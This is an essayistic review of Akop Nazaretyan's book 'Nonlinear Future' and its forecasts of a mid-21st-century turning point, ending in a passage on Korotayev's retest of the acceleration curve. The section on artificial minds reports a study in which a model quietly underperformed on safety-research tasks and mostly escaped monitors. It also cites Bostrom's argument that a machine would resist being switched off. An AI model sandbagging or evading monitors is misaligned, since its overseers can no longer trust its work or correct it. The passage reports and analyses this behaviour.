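# Akop Nazaretyan's "Nonlinear Future": megahistory, synergetics and the coming century

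## The book and its case against linear forecasting

*Nonlinear Future* (*Нелинейное будущее*) is a 2013 book by the Russian scholar Akop Nazaretyan (1948–2019) about how to forecast the coming century. Nazaretyan treats the history of the cosmos, life and human society as a single process, 13.75 billion years long. On Earth, the intervals between the major turning points in this process have grown shorter over roughly the last 4.5 billion years. If the intervals keep shrinking as they have so far, they will reach zero around the middle of the 21st century, and he wanted to know what could come after that. He thought most forecasters never considered this question because they simply extended the trends of their own day.

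Nazaretyan trained as a psychologist and also wrote about crowds and rumours. He headed the Center for Mega-History and System Forecasting at the Institute of Oriental Studies of the Russian Academy of Sciences in Moscow. The 2013 title page also names "Russia 2045", a movement that the entrepreneur Dmitry Itskov founded in 2011 to move human minds into artificial bodies by 2045.

Three editions appeared in three years. Infra-M published the third, Nazaretyan's *Нелинейное будущее* (2015), in January of that year, at 512 pages. No later edition is known. Nazaretyan instead presented the argument in English-language articles, among them *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle* (2017) and *The Polyfurcation Century* (2018). For the third edition he drew on seminars, interviews and television discussions of the first two, added newer scientific data and changed the subtitle.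 The parts and chapters match those of 2013, and the only section titles that differ are those on the industrial West, on the absence of any sign of alien civilizations, and on theology. The largest visible addition is a glossary of more than 800 terms, almost 70 pages long. The publisher calls the glossary "expanded", but the 2013 table of contents doesn't list one, so the 2014 edition probably introduced a shorter version.

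Part I, "Megatrends and mechanisms of evolution", fills about 260 pages of the third edition and covers human history before going back to the Big Bang. Part II, on the future, has about 110 pages. Forecasting books don't usually spend more than two thirds of their argument on the past. Nazaretyan does so because of the two fields he works in.

### Megahistory and synergetics

Megahistory is the study of cosmic, biological and human history as one continuous process. English-speaking scholars mostly call it Big History, a term the historian David Christian introduced. Nazaretyan (2005) recounts in *Western and Russian Traditions of Big History* that Russian authors arrived at "Universal History" and "Mega-History" around the same time.

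The field could hardly have existed much earlier. In the 1930s the biochemist Vladimir Vernadsky described humanity as a force in the history of the Earth, but he still believed that the universe was infinite and had always been the same. In such a universe, evolution on Earth was only a local, temporary fluctuation. Two advances removed this obstacle. Relativistic cosmology showed that the universe has a history, and research on self-organization showed how an open system can move away from equilibrium without breaking the laws of thermodynamics.

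Nazaretyan finds one direction in the history of the universe. Matter went from a hot plasma of elementary particles to stars and organic molecules, life from bacteria to complex ecosystems, and people from pebble tools to post-industrial society. Each step produced something less probable than what came before. The world, in his phrase, has been getting "stranger". He calls this an empirical generalization, reached by comparing the findings of different disciplines.

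This generalization covers only a very thin slice of the world, as Nazaretyan concedes. Most matter never formed atoms, a tiny portion of the atoms went into organic molecules, and a single biological family became social in the human sense. The rising line therefore follows the most complex thing in existence at each date, and the people who draw it are its latest point. Stephen Jay Gould made the corresponding objection for biology in *Full House* (1996). If life starts near the minimum of complexity and then varies at random, its most complex member will tend to grow more complex over time even though nothing drives it upwards. A rising maximum alone does not establish a law, so Nazaretyan looks for further evidence in the regular shortening of the intervals between great transitions.

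His second field, synergetics, is the theory of self-organization in systems far from equilibrium. The name is used in Russia and in Germany, where the physicist Hermann Haken coined it. The standard example is a pan of oil heated from below. When the heating is gentle, the oil stays still and heat passes upward through it. Above a critical temperature difference between bottom and top, the oil starts to roll in regular cells, and disturbances too small to measure determine which way each cell turns. Physicists call a point where a system can go either way a bifurcation. The cells last only as long as heat keeps flowing through them.

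Living things also depend on a flow of energy. In the 1930s, the Soviet biophysicist Erwin Bauer introduced the term "sustainable non-equilibrium" to describe how an organism survives by working constantly against the pressure of its surroundings, using energy it must take from other systems. Nazaretyan extends the idea to societies. He complains that most Western versions of Big History reduce everything to matter and energy and treat mind as a by-product. He counts knowledge and culture among the causes of what happens, because a society uses them to keep itself away from equilibrium. If so, an inventory of physical resources could never be enough to predict a society's future.

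Other Russian writers also expected much more of synergetics than a theory of fluids and lasers. Knyazeva and Kurdyumov, in *Синергетика и принципы коэволюции сложных систем* ("Synergetics and the Principles of Coevolution of Complex Systems"), present it as a new outlook on the world and on oneself, and connect it with the hope of predicting the course of history. The mathematics falls well short of supporting that hope. A physicist can write down the equations for the oil and calculate when the cells will form, but nobody has such equations for a society. When Nazaretyan speaks of instability in history, he is drawing a comparison, possibly a very good one, that has to be supported by historical evidence.

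### Polyfurcation and the three attractors

A bifurcation usually has two branches. Nazaretyan uses "polyfurcation" for an unstable phase from which a system can go on to one of several new states, and in his 2017 article Nazaretyan expects a global one near the middle of this century. The states are his attractors. In general an attractor is a condition, or a set of conditions, towards which a system tends to settle. He distinguishes three:

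- a simple attractor, where the system becomes simpler and decays;
- a horizontal strange attractor, where it stabilizes at the complexity it has reached;
- a vertical strange attractor, where it leaps to greater complexity and so moves further from its natural state.

"Natural" here means probable, the state things fall into when nobody works to prevent it. The vertical outcome is an ascent to a more demanding way of life, not a return to nature.

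Nazaretyan borrows terms from chaos theory to classify outcomes, but he does not use them in their mathematical sense. David Ruelle and Floris Takens introduced the term "strange attractor" in 1971 for a set of states with an intricate geometry, on which a system wanders without ever repeating itself. Paths from almost identical starting points on it usually diverge quickly. The definition does not involve progress or the survival of complexity. A toy weather model with three variables has a strange attractor but never becomes more complex. The steady cycle of an idealized heartbeat is a simple attractor, even though it keeps an animal alive. Nazaretyan's labels "horizontal" and "vertical" have no counterpart in the mathematics.

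### Forecasts that went wrong

Nazaretyan argues against conventional futurology in the Introductory Notes, "On forecasting in jest and in earnest", and the Introduction. His main concept is the gradient of nonlinearity, which is how sharply a process departs from its current trend. A forecast that underestimates this gradient is "situationally linear", even if it projects a curve. One of his examples is Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population tends to double at regular intervals while food supply grows only by equal steps, so hunger must hold numbers down. The forecast was situationally linear because Malthus took both patterns as given. Farmers later raised yields far beyond what he allowed for, and families in richer countries began to have fewer children.

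The forecasts about horse manure are a simpler example of the same point. In the usual version, *The Times* warned in 1894 that London's streets would be under nine feet of manure within fifty years, but the motor car then replaced the horse. Searches of the newspaper's archive have not found the article. Cities did have a problem with manure, but the anecdote is weak evidence about forecasters.

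Friedrich Engels and Francis Fukuyama erred differently, by expecting change to stop. Engels wrote in *Anti-Dühring* (1878), after the Franco-Prussian War, that weapons had become so perfect that no further advance could revolutionize warfare. Hiram Maxim built his machine gun six years later. Fukuyama suggested in his 1989 essay "The End of History?" that liberal democracy might be the final form of government. His defenders reply that he meant there was no better idea, not that wars and upheavals would end, so his forecast failed less clearly than Engels's.

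A list of failures does not show how often extrapolation fails. Gordon Moore's extrapolation of the number of components on a chip, which he revised in 1975 to a doubling every two years, held for about four decades. Nazaretyan can accept such cases, since he objects to extrapolating through periods when the gradient is steep. But a forecaster then has to know beforehand whether a period will be steep, and knowing in hindsight that Malthus's forecast failed does not help with that.

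### The dispute with "The Limits to Growth"

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) is harder to criticize than any of these. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens wrote it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for the Club of Rome, an international circle of scientists, officials and industrialists. Their computer model, World3, links population, industrial output, food, non-renewable resources and pollution. In the run with no policy changes, growing industry depletes resources. As the easily extracted deposits run out, extraction takes up more and more capital, until too little remains to replace worn-out machinery. Industry then contracts, farming loses the supplies it gets from industry, and population falls during the 21st century.

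Nazaretyan attacks a figure from the 2004 update of the book, which put humanity already about 20% above what the Earth can sustain. The figure rests on the ecological footprint, a measure that Mathis Wackernagel helped to develop. Researchers add up the productive land and sea that people need for food, timber, buildings and the absorption of their carbon dioxide, then divide the total by the productive area available. For 1999, Wackernagel and colleagues obtained a ratio of about 1.2.

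Nazaretyan objects that this treats variables as constants. The number of people that land can support depends on what they know how to do with it. Before farming, the whole planet held perhaps a few million people, and with foragers' methods today's population would exceed its capacity about a thousandfold. The objection is strong against the 20% figure. Roughly half of the 1999 footprint was the forest that would have been needed to absorb carbon dioxide, so a different energy supply could by itself have brought the ratio below one. The figure describes the load under present techniques, not a fixed limit.

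The objection is much weaker against World3. Crop yields in the model rise with investment, and the Limits team ran it with doubled resources and with technologies that cut pollution, save materials and raise yields by up to 4% a year. Doubling the resources alone led to collapse from pollution instead of scarcity. Better technology postponed the decline and could soften it, but it required capital and took decades to spread, while growth continued. The team's best reply to Nazaretyan is therefore that a society can overshoot even a limit it is able to move, if it acts too late. The 1972 book also described its graphs as indications of "behavioral tendencies", not as exact predictions for particular years.

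Later checks have been more favourable to the model than its reputation suggests. Graham Turner found in 2008 that three decades of data fairly closely followed the 1972 run that assumed no policy change. In 2021 Gaya Herrington compared newer data with four scenarios from the later version of the model. The best fits were a scenario with ample resources, which ends in a collapse driven by pollution, and one with rapid technological progress, which ends in a milder decline. Arjuna Nebel and colleagues refitted the model's parameters to recent data in 2023 and still obtained overshoot and collapse, with some peaks higher and a little later.

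This evidence supports World3 as a description of growth, but it is a weak test of the turning point, because the scenarios stay close together until about now and separate only afterwards. A model could therefore fit fifty years of growth and still be wrong about the decline. Nazaretyan's argument has a similar weakness, because technology's past success in moving the limits does not guarantee that it will do so in time again.

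Nazaretyan also thinks the Limits school worries about the wrong limit. In the abstract of the third edition, he says the decisive obstacle is the "suicidal unreadiness" of intelligence to cope with its own growing power, not a limit on how far people can control matter and energy. This view is based on his hypothesis of techno-humanitarian balance, which holds that more powerful technology requires better cultural restraints. His criticism of World3 holds on this point, because the model has no variable for war or for self-restraint between groups.

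### Nazaretyan's own method

In place of situationally linear forecasting, Nazaretyan proposes a procedure in four steps.

1. Extrapolate a trend until it leads to an impossible or unbearable result. This locates the crisis. For the coming century he uses the curve of ever shorter evolutionary phases.
2. List the attractors, that is, the states in which the system could settle once the trend has broken.
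3. State the price of each outcome, including the best one. A leap to greater complexity takes a society further from its natural state, so people have to give up something to get there and work harder to stay there.
4. Draft practical measures that make the preferred outcome more likely.

The third step separates Nazaretyan from utopian writers, because it requires anyone who recommends a future to say what its inhabitants will lose. The second step is weaker than it looks, because decline, stability and growth cover nearly everything a system can do. A forecast that lists all three cannot fail, but nobody can learn from it what to expect until someone assigns probabilities to the branches or names signs by which to recognize them.

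The fourth step explains Nazaretyan's interest in what he calls the "self-non-fulfilling prophecy". Robert Merton made the opposite idea, the self-fulfilling prophecy, famous in 1948. In his example, a rumour that a bank will fail leads its customers to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. In Nazaretyan's version, a warning leads people to prevent what it predicts. For example, chemists warned in the 1970s that certain refrigerants and spray-can gases would destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out, and the worst of the predicted damage did not happen. In the 2018 article, Nazaretyan says that the activities of the generations now alive will determine what form his own predicted turning point takes. He agrees on this with the Limits team, who also wanted their warning to prevent what they forecast.

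Forecasts of catastrophe are difficult to judge by their results. If the catastrophe doesn't come, the warning may have prevented it, or the forecast may have been wrong from the start. To tell which, we have to look at whether people acted on the warning. Warnings about the ozone layer led to a treaty that reduced emissions, but there is no similar link between Malthus's warning and the higher crop yields that proved him wrong. If Nazaretyan's mid-century crisis doesn't arrive, a defender of his forecast would have to show that people prevented the crisis by acting on the warning.

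Nazaretyan's procedure begins with an extrapolation, which he criticizes others for using. He answers that Malthus extended a trend to find out what the world would look like, whereas he extends one to find out where it can no longer continue. The difference is real, but it does not separate him from the Limits to Growth team, who also followed growth to the point where it breaks down. His date for the crisis also remains open to the same criticism, because to place it near 2050 he has to treat a variable as a constant and assume that the phases will keep shortening at their old rate until then.

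In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population data, and it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has now passed, and some 8.3 billion people are alive. The trend had to break, because population cannot be infinite, but it broke about sixty years early, when the growth rate peaked in the 1960s and began to fall. The population did not suddenly collapse when this happened. An extrapolation of this kind gives only the latest possible date for the end of a trend. Nazaretyan treats the date from his own extrapolation as the approximate date of a crisis, which requires evidence from outside the curve.

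## The coming century: threats, machines and possible outcomes

Part II is about what could follow the Snooks–Panov Vertical, the mid-century point at which the shrinking intervals reach zero. Nazaretyan thinks this depends on whether the laws of nature limit what intelligence can do, and whether intelligence can control itself well enough to survive its own power (§2.1.1.2). He finds no such natural limit in principle, and he leaves the question of self-control open.

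### Power and self-control

For most of the 20th century, physicists treated mind as a by-product of matter, with no effect on the universe at large. Nazaretyan (2013), in *Середина XXI века* ("The Middle of the 21st Century"), takes Steven Weinberg as the representative of this view. He paraphrases Weinberg as saying that only an understanding of the inevitable end gives the farce of human existence a touch of high tragedy. Weinberg's sentence, in *The First Three Minutes* (1977), was about the effort to understand the universe, not its end.

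Nazaretyan replies that intelligence has long been a geological force on Earth, so nobody can rule out a larger role in advance. He also draws on the psychology of problem solving to argue that a constant in one model can become a controllable variable in a broader one. Engineers have solved hundreds of supposedly insoluble problems this way, without overturning the laws that seemed to forbid a solution. In flight, for example, gravity still acts on the aeroplane, but the wing adds a force that a simpler model leaves out.

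The examples show that people often mistake a practical obstacle for a law of nature, but not that every law can eventually be overcome. Inventors have tried for centuries to build a perpetual-motion machine, and none has succeeded. Nazaretyan also credits the school of the physicist Lee Smolin with the idea that advanced civilizations create new universes through black holes. Smolin's own hypothesis doesn't require civilizations, and it was the cosmologist Edward Harrison who added intelligent creators in 1995.

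This disagreement matters little for the next hundred years, since nobody expects engineers to reach the limits of physics by then. Self-control matters much sooner, and Nazaretyan suspects that the "laws of psychology" could be stricter than the laws of physics. If every civilization destroys itself at some level of technology, control over the cosmos remains an abstract possibility. He also believes that the long era in which complexity grew spontaneously is ending, so any further evolution would have to be deliberate.

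### Genetic load

One of the two main threats Nazaretyan identifies is a side effect of medicine (§2.1.2.2). Children who would once have died now grow up and have children, so harmful mutations that natural selection used to remove stay in the population. Geneticists call the resulting loss of fitness the genetic load, and Hermann Muller warned about it in 1950. Nazaretyan regards the accumulation as irreversible and says each generation depends more than the last on medicine, hygiene and the rest of its artificial environment.

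Harmful mutations do accumulate when selection does not remove them, but far too slowly for Nazaretyan's timetable. The geneticist Michael Lynch estimated in 2010 that, without such selection, new mutations lower human fitness by at least 1% per generation, and perhaps by as much as 5%. About three generations will pass by 2100, so the total loss would be 3% at the lower rate and 14% at the higher. At the lower rate, fitness would take almost two thousand years to halve. Lynch expected a substantial decline over the next few centuries unless people found new means of genetic intervention.

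Selection has not stopped either. Many pregnancies with severe chromosomal errors end in miscarriage, and some genetic conditions still prevent people from having children. In a 2016 article Nazaretyan calls the accumulation of genetic load "exponential", but mutation adds about the same amount in each generation. He also includes genetic load among the calculations that he says confirm a turning point around 2050, but accumulation at these rates cannot confirm it.

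His point about dependence is stronger. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with a gene-editing therapy designed for a mutation that would otherwise probably have killed him. The treatment edited cells in his liver but was not intended to change his reproductive cells, so a descendant could inherit the mutation and need the same care.

### Knowledge of mass destruction

The other threat is dangerous technology within reach of small groups (§2.1.2.3). Nazaretyan calls this "knowledge of mass destruction", a phrase he takes from Bill Joy, co-founder of Sun Microsystems. In the essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (2000), Joy pointed out that an atomic bomb requires rare materials and large installations, while genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would require mainly knowledge. He also warned that some products of these technologies could copy themselves.

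Nazaretyan adds that the boundary between weapons, industrial tools and household goods is disappearing. He compares this with the Old Stone Age, when people hunted, worked and killed with the same tools. New weapons are becoming cheaper, and states and sane governments are losing control of them.

The clearest recent evidence comes from computer crime. In August 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including health-care providers and government bodies, and to extort them, work that had previously required a team.

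In biology the evidence is mixed. Jasper Götting and colleagues found in 2025 that an OpenAI model, o3, outscored 94% of expert virologists on difficult laboratory questions in the experts' own specialities. But growing a virus also takes practical skill. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks, some with AI models and some with only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core sequence, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Today's models are much stronger, so the trial is little guide to the current risk. It does show that laboratory skill was still an obstacle then, as it had been for Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect whose attempts to spread anthrax failed in 1993 despite its money and trained scientists.

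Defenders also adapt, as Nazaretyan would expect from his idea of "fitting", the period in which a culture learns to control a new technology. In 2025, Bruce Wittmann and colleagues showed that AI tools could redesign toxins so that the software DNA suppliers use to check orders often missed them. The team restricted the details while suppliers received a patch, which caught about 97% of the redesigned sequences most likely to work. The patch still missed about 3%, which matters a great deal if a single success can kill many people.

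### Nuclear war and a halt to technology

Nazaretyan worried less about nuclear weapons because he thought humanity had largely adapted to them. He distinguishes a threat, which is anything that could do harm, from a danger, which also depends on how ready people are to meet it. A veteran and a recruit at the front face the same threat, but the recruit is in more danger. By the late 1970s, he argues, the threat of nuclear war remained but the danger had fallen, because the idea that such a war was unacceptable had passed from conscious reasoning into the mass subconscious. As evidence he cites the superpowers' compliance with the 1963 ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and the pressure of public opinion on France and China, which had not signed it.

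He goes further and says that a weapon saves lives once people have adjusted to it. His example is India and Pakistan, but he was wrong to believe that their regular armed clashes had stopped after both acquired the bomb. Both countries tested weapons in May 1998 and fought the Kargil war a year later. Indian aircraft struck inside Pakistan in 2019, and in May 2025 the two countries attacked each other with missiles, drones and aircraft for four days. One can still defend the weaker claim that nuclear weapons have helped to keep these conflicts limited. But leaders who trust the other side not to escalate may be more willing to risk smaller clashes.

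Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was a harder test. Russian leaders repeatedly hinted at nuclear use and in 2024 loosened their published conditions for it, but they did not use a nuclear weapon, even after Ukrainian drones hit strategic bombers in June 2025. Nazaretyan's forecast has held so far, but his explanation, a taboo in the mass subconscious, seems less secure. Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino reported in 2017 that nearly 60% of the Americans they surveyed approved of a nuclear strike on an Iranian city that would kill 100,000 civilians, if it saved about 20,000 American soldiers.

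A war could also start by accident. In September 1983, several years after the danger had supposedly fallen, a Soviet warning system registered sunlight on clouds as American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026.

Joy's remedy was to give up research in the most dangerous fields, but Nazaretyan considered a halt to technology harmful. In the 2018 article he describes progress as an alternative to a system's destruction, not as a path from worse to better. A society's normal activity gradually damages the conditions it depends on, so old methods stop working even if nobody invents new ones. For example, bacteria keep evolving resistance to antibiotics, so a ban on new drugs would leave patients worse off every year.

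This is a good argument against stopping everything, but Joy proposed stopping only some things. In December 2024, 38 scientists writing in *Science* warned against creating "mirror" bacteria, built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life, because immune systems might fail to recognize them. Several of the scientists had worked towards creating such organisms. The rest of medicine can advance without that research, and nothing in Nazaretyan's account of progress counts against forgoing it.

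### Three outcomes and what they cost

Nazaretyan sorts the possible outcomes by his three attractors (§2.1.2.4). Under the simple attractor, civilization collapses through war with cheap new weapons, ecological catastrophe or biological degeneration. The decline could take days or millennia, and it ends with an Earth as lifeless as the Moon. But a lifeless Earth doesn't follow from the collapse of civilization. The biosphere survived the extinction at the end of the Permian period, about 252 million years ago, which destroyed most marine species. Microbes deep in the rock would probably survive anything people could do, though human extinction would still be an enormous loss.

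Under the horizontal attractor, society stays near its present complexity. Nazaretyan compares this state to the Lotka–Volterra model from ecology, in which predator and prey numbers rise and fall in repeating cycles but neither species develops further. He also compares it, with some irony, to the "bright communist tomorrow". In his 2018 version, people move their main activities into virtual reality. He expects this society to last for a while and then decay because it no longer does the work that keeps it from equilibrium.

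In the vertical attractor, evolution moves beyond Earth, with a mind that is probably no longer human in the present sense. Nazaretyan warns that this outcome is the hardest to describe, because people have to talk about the future in the language of the past. He recalls how difficult it was to explain farming to hunter-gatherers. He thinks the meanings of "human", "machine" and "death" are already shifting, so even sincere descriptions made today may mislead.

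Alexander Panov, a physicist in Moscow, expects evolution to level off after the Vertical. Graeme Snooks, an economist in Australia, expects it to keep accelerating indefinitely. Nazaretyan calls both forecasts close to utopias because neither accounts for the harms involved. To maintain a plateau, somebody would have to stop people from doing things that upset it. Acceleration also could not continue past the Vertical under the same rule if every interval is a fixed fraction of the one before, because infinitely many such intervals fit into a finite time.

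Nazaretyan expects this century to end the history of the "biological" human being, even in the vertical outcome he prefers, and the main question for him is how. That is a very large claim to rest on an extrapolated curve and a genetic process that takes centuries. It also leaves his readers with an uncomfortable choice, since those who value human life in its present form might see the vertical outcome as another kind of extinction.

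### Artificial minds

Nazaretyan answers that worry with his account of artificial intelligence. He argues that people who fear AI will turn against its makers wrongly separate the artificial from the natural, and intellect from morality.

Nazaretyan considers the adult human mind already artificial. Culture gives meaning to even the simplest sensations, and words can change how they feel, sometimes from unpleasant to pleasant. Only the biological substrate and a few basic needs remain natural. He therefore places human and machine minds on one continuum and thinks the likely path is symbiosis, with people gradually combining their bodies and brains with constructed parts.

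Nazaretyan thinks constructed parts would solve the problem of genetic load and could also make people less inclined to fight. Some groups of neurons in the brain's limbic system produce fear and anger. If they stay inactive for long, he says, they become easier to excite, so people in peaceful times start to provoke conflicts and then look for ideologies to justify them. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz made a similar claim in *On Aggression* (1963). Later researchers found little evidence that aggression builds up through disuse, and without that mechanism the case for rebuilding the brain is much weaker.

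The continuum also has a gap. The basic needs that Nazaretyan sets aside as natural include much of what makes people care about one another, such as pain and attachment. A machine could absorb human culture without having any of these needs. AI has also developed mostly outside the body so far. People consult chatbots and delegate work to software agents, while brain implants remain experimental and few patients have them.

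On morality, Nazaretyan cites Socrates and Confucius, who held that intelligence and goodness belong together, and then turns to history. He argues that societies whose power outgrew their restraint destroyed themselves. The intelligence that survived carries the memory of those disasters, and he sees no reason why it should forget them on a new substrate. In his view, a mind with great power and poor self-restraint would not be viable. He considers wars between people and cyborgs good material for films but implausible.

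Nazaretyan is answering Joy here, and also Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec expected robots to displace humanity and was fairly content with the prospect, because he regarded them as our descendants. In the argument that Joy took from Moravec's *Robot* (1999), superior machines outcompete people for matter, energy and space until people can no longer afford to live. This requires no hatred or war, and the robots could remain perfectly peaceful among themselves. Nazaretyan's argument applies much better to the killer robots of films than to economic competition.

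Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, denied the link between intellect and morality. In "The Superintelligent Will" (2012) he argued that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. A machine might be brilliant at planning and have no goal except making paper clips. It would still have reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, because both help with nearly any goal.

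Bostrom's thesis and Nazaretyan's could both be true, because Bostrom's is about what is possible and Nazaretyan's is about what is likely to last. Today's language models offer Nazaretyan some support that few people could have foreseen in 2013, since they learn from an immense body of human writing that includes the record of past catastrophes. But a model can learn about restraint from that writing without becoming restrained itself.

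His own theory also counts against him. The idea of techno-humanitarian balance makes sense only if a society can gain power without matching restraint, and he argues that many did. By his account such societies collapsed in the end, but only after they had done their damage. A reckless machine might likewise prove unviable only after it had killed people. A mind could also have enough restraint to keep itself alive and still harm others.

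OpenAI reported in "Covert underperformance on safety research tasks" (November 2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10% of the graded items when matched coding tasks were presented as safety research, and about 16% when they were presented as capabilities research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no gap. The poorer work was associated with signs of ethical doubt in the model, which fits Nazaretyan's view that scruples grow with intelligence. But the model did worse work without saying so instead of openly refusing, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. OpenAI did not find the exact cause, and two models cannot establish a trend. Even so, people who must rely on a machine need to be able to see its restraint, and Nazaretyan's argument does not assure them that they will.

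### A worldview without an enemy

Nazaretyan expects human and machine minds to merge, so he looks for the remedy in what people believe (§§2.2.1–2.2.2). Groups have always held together by opposing other groups. Religions and political ideologies reduced violence among their own members, gave them a purpose in life and directed aggression at outsiders. In *Beyond Ideologies*, Nazaretyan expects this mechanism to threaten planetary civilization within decades.

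Nazaretyan calls this pattern "delayed dysfunction". A solution works at first, but its side effects accumulate until it worsens the instability it once reduced. Hostility towards outsiders could keep peace at home when people fought with spears, but it becomes suicidal when weapons can destroy both sides. He wants to replace it with solidarity around a common cause that is not directed against anyone, and his 2018 article proposes an international educational programme to teach this. He admits that humanity has little experience of such solidarity. After long periods without war, he writes, life loses its meaning for many people and they begin to miss their demons.

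The psychological evidence supports the remedy more than the diagnosis. Marilynn Brewer argued in 1999 that attachment to one's own group does not require hostility to others, and that the two have partly separate causes. If she is right, people would not have to give up their nations or religions to live in peace. In a 1954 experiment, Muzafer Sherif and colleagues used contests to set two groups of boys at an Oklahoma summer camp against each other. Bringing the groups together for meals did not end the hostility, but joint tasks such as restoring the camp's water supply reduced it. However, the experimenters had created the quarrel only days earlier, and they controlled the camp in a way that no one controls states.

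Nazaretyan's own politics show how hard the advice is to follow. In the 2016 article, he tells Russians that a national idea can work only if it rests on what their country can do for the whole planet, and he rejects the search for one in medieval religion. He also blames the instability after the Cold War largely on the euphoria and incompetence of Western leaders. Six years before Russia began the largest war in Europe since 1945, he argued that the country could preserve the world system as he thought the Soviet Union once had.

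### Natural selection among planets

Nazaretyan places this remedy in a cosmic setting that he first proposed in a 1991 book on intelligence in the universe. He suggests that planetary civilizations undergo a form of natural selection. He relies on a principle from systems theory that every possible event happens somewhere, so if life or society could have collapsed at each past turning point, it did so on other planets. In his account, a few civilizations, perhaps only one, will pass the "test of maturity" and go on to shape the cosmos, while the rest are expendable material for universal history.

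In biology, selection works on things that reproduce and pass on their traits. Nazaretyan's civilizations either survive a single test or don't, so "filter" would be a better word than "selection". The principle that everything possible happens is also doubtful in a finite region of space, where a sufficiently rare event may never occur.

Nazaretyan thinks astronomers may have found no sign of other civilizations because those civilizations failed to control themselves and destroyed themselves. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord offered a simpler explanation in 2018. Scientists are so uncertain about how often life and intelligence arise that there is a substantial chance we are alone in the observable universe, even if no civilization ever destroyed itself. The lack of signs is therefore weak evidence for Nazaretyan's explanation.

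Earth's record of past crises doesn't offer much reassurance either. Nazaretyan recognizes that people can discuss the past only because every crisis on this planet ended well enough for them to exist. The same would be true of any observers, however slim their chances had been, so nobody can infer from this record how likely humanity is to survive the next crisis.

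## Reception and retesting since 2013

Most of the people who have written about *Nonlinear Future* knew Nazaretyan and worked on the same questions. Few outsiders have reviewed it critically. Andrey Korotayev, a historian who was one of the book's official reviewers, has written the most detailed criticism of the curve of ever shorter evolutionary phases, from which Nazaretyan takes his mid-century date.

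### The official reviewers

As is usual for Russian academic books, the third edition lists the scholars who assessed it before publication: Korotayev, Panov, the biologist Alexander Markov and the psychologist Viktor Petrenko. All four had some connection with the argument. The Snooks–Panov Vertical is partly named after Panov, who calculated when the shrinking intervals would reach zero. Korotayev and Markov had written a book together on hyperbolic growth in nature and society. Nazaretyan uses Petrenko's experiments as evidence that strong emotions make people's picture of the world more primitive.

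Panov's support was the least independent. Panov (2019) recalls in an obituary article, *А. П. Назаретян и универсальная эволюция* ("A. P. Nazaretyan and Universal Evolution"), that he read Nazaretyan's 2001 book on the crises of civilization and felt like a complete idiot for not having seen it all before. He first presented his own calculation in November 2003. By his account, Nazaretyan had already proposed a single law of acceleration for biology and society in 1991, and the two men later talked for many hours and influenced each other. Panov also used a later edition of the book as one of the sources for his list of evolutionary transitions. His calculation therefore quantified an idea Nazaretyan already held, partly with Nazaretyan's own material.

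Korotayev's *Book review* (2008) of Nazaretyan's *Anthropology of Violence and Culture of Self-Organization* appeared five years before *Nonlinear Future*. It was mostly a sympathetic summary, but he called one claim "very risky": that appeals for disarmament were mostly counterproductive rhetoric, because societies had survived by improving their self-restraint and only occasionally by giving up weapons. Korotayev also rejected the forecast that civilization would either collapse or break through into space within decades. His own research pointed to a transition that had begun in the late 18th century and would probably end in the coming decades, without a "Doomsday".

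### Nazaretyan's later articles

Nazaretyan kept the mid-century date in his articles of 2015–2018 but became more pessimistic. In 2003 the astronomer Martin Rees had given civilization an even chance of surviving the century. Nazaretyan had agreed, but by 2017 he thought this too optimistic. His 2018 article also cites a fourth edition of the book, dated 2017, so the 2015 edition may not have been the last.

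In the first decade of the century, wars, repression and crime killed about 500,000 people a year, or roughly 7 in every 100,000, which Nazaretyan considered the lowest rate in history. He hoped that films and computer games would keep replacing real violence. He writes that since 2011 a longing for "small victorious wars" had spread from the United States and some Muslim regions to other parts of the world, and he concedes that he may have underestimated how quickly irrational moods change. Later war figures support his worry, as the Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted about 237,000 deaths from organized violence in 2022, the most since 1994. But his earlier hope was the kind of forecast he criticized in others, because it extended the trend of a single calm decade.

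In the 2018 article Nazaretyan adds that war and peace are becoming hard to tell apart. He estimates that up to 25 million people died in the conflicts of the Cold War, although he found no more than four officially declared wars after 1945. He now thinks that civilization could slide back to medieval conditions, and then further, without most people noticing. This makes his forecast harder to test, because if few people would recognize the crisis, someone could claim that it began at almost any date.

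The educational programme in that article grew out of a paper that the Global Challenges Foundation in Stockholm invited him to write in December 2016. He wanted clubs and public universities to teach the shared history of the cosmos, life and humanity, then the history of technology and self-restraint, and finally the scenarios for the future. He also proposed to help Western politicians write electoral programmes along these lines. He allowed about half a year for organization and expected the full campaign to start a year after that. This timetable is very short given his view that people had built their solidarity on common enemies since the earliest times.

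### Korotayev's retest

The 2018 article repeats that the researchers who extended the curve were "nearly unanimous" about the middle of the century, where Nazaretyan had written "unanimous" a year earlier. Korotayev disputed this in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, published later in 2018 in the same journal. Nazaretyan died in February 2019, and no reply from him is known. Korotayev's updated version (2025), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, sets out the data and the mathematics in full.

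Korotayev uses two lists of milestones. Panov's has 20 entries, from the origin of life 4 billion years ago to the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991. Theodore Modis, a forecaster in Geneva, compiled the other, which has 27 entries, from the formation of the Milky Way to the internet and the sequencing of the human genome. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil used Modis's list in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

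For each milestone, Korotayev counts the years until the next one and divides 1 by that number. If the next milestone came a hundred years later, for example, the rate of change is 0.01 per year. He then looks for the curve that best fits these rates, in the form

y = C / (t* − t)^β

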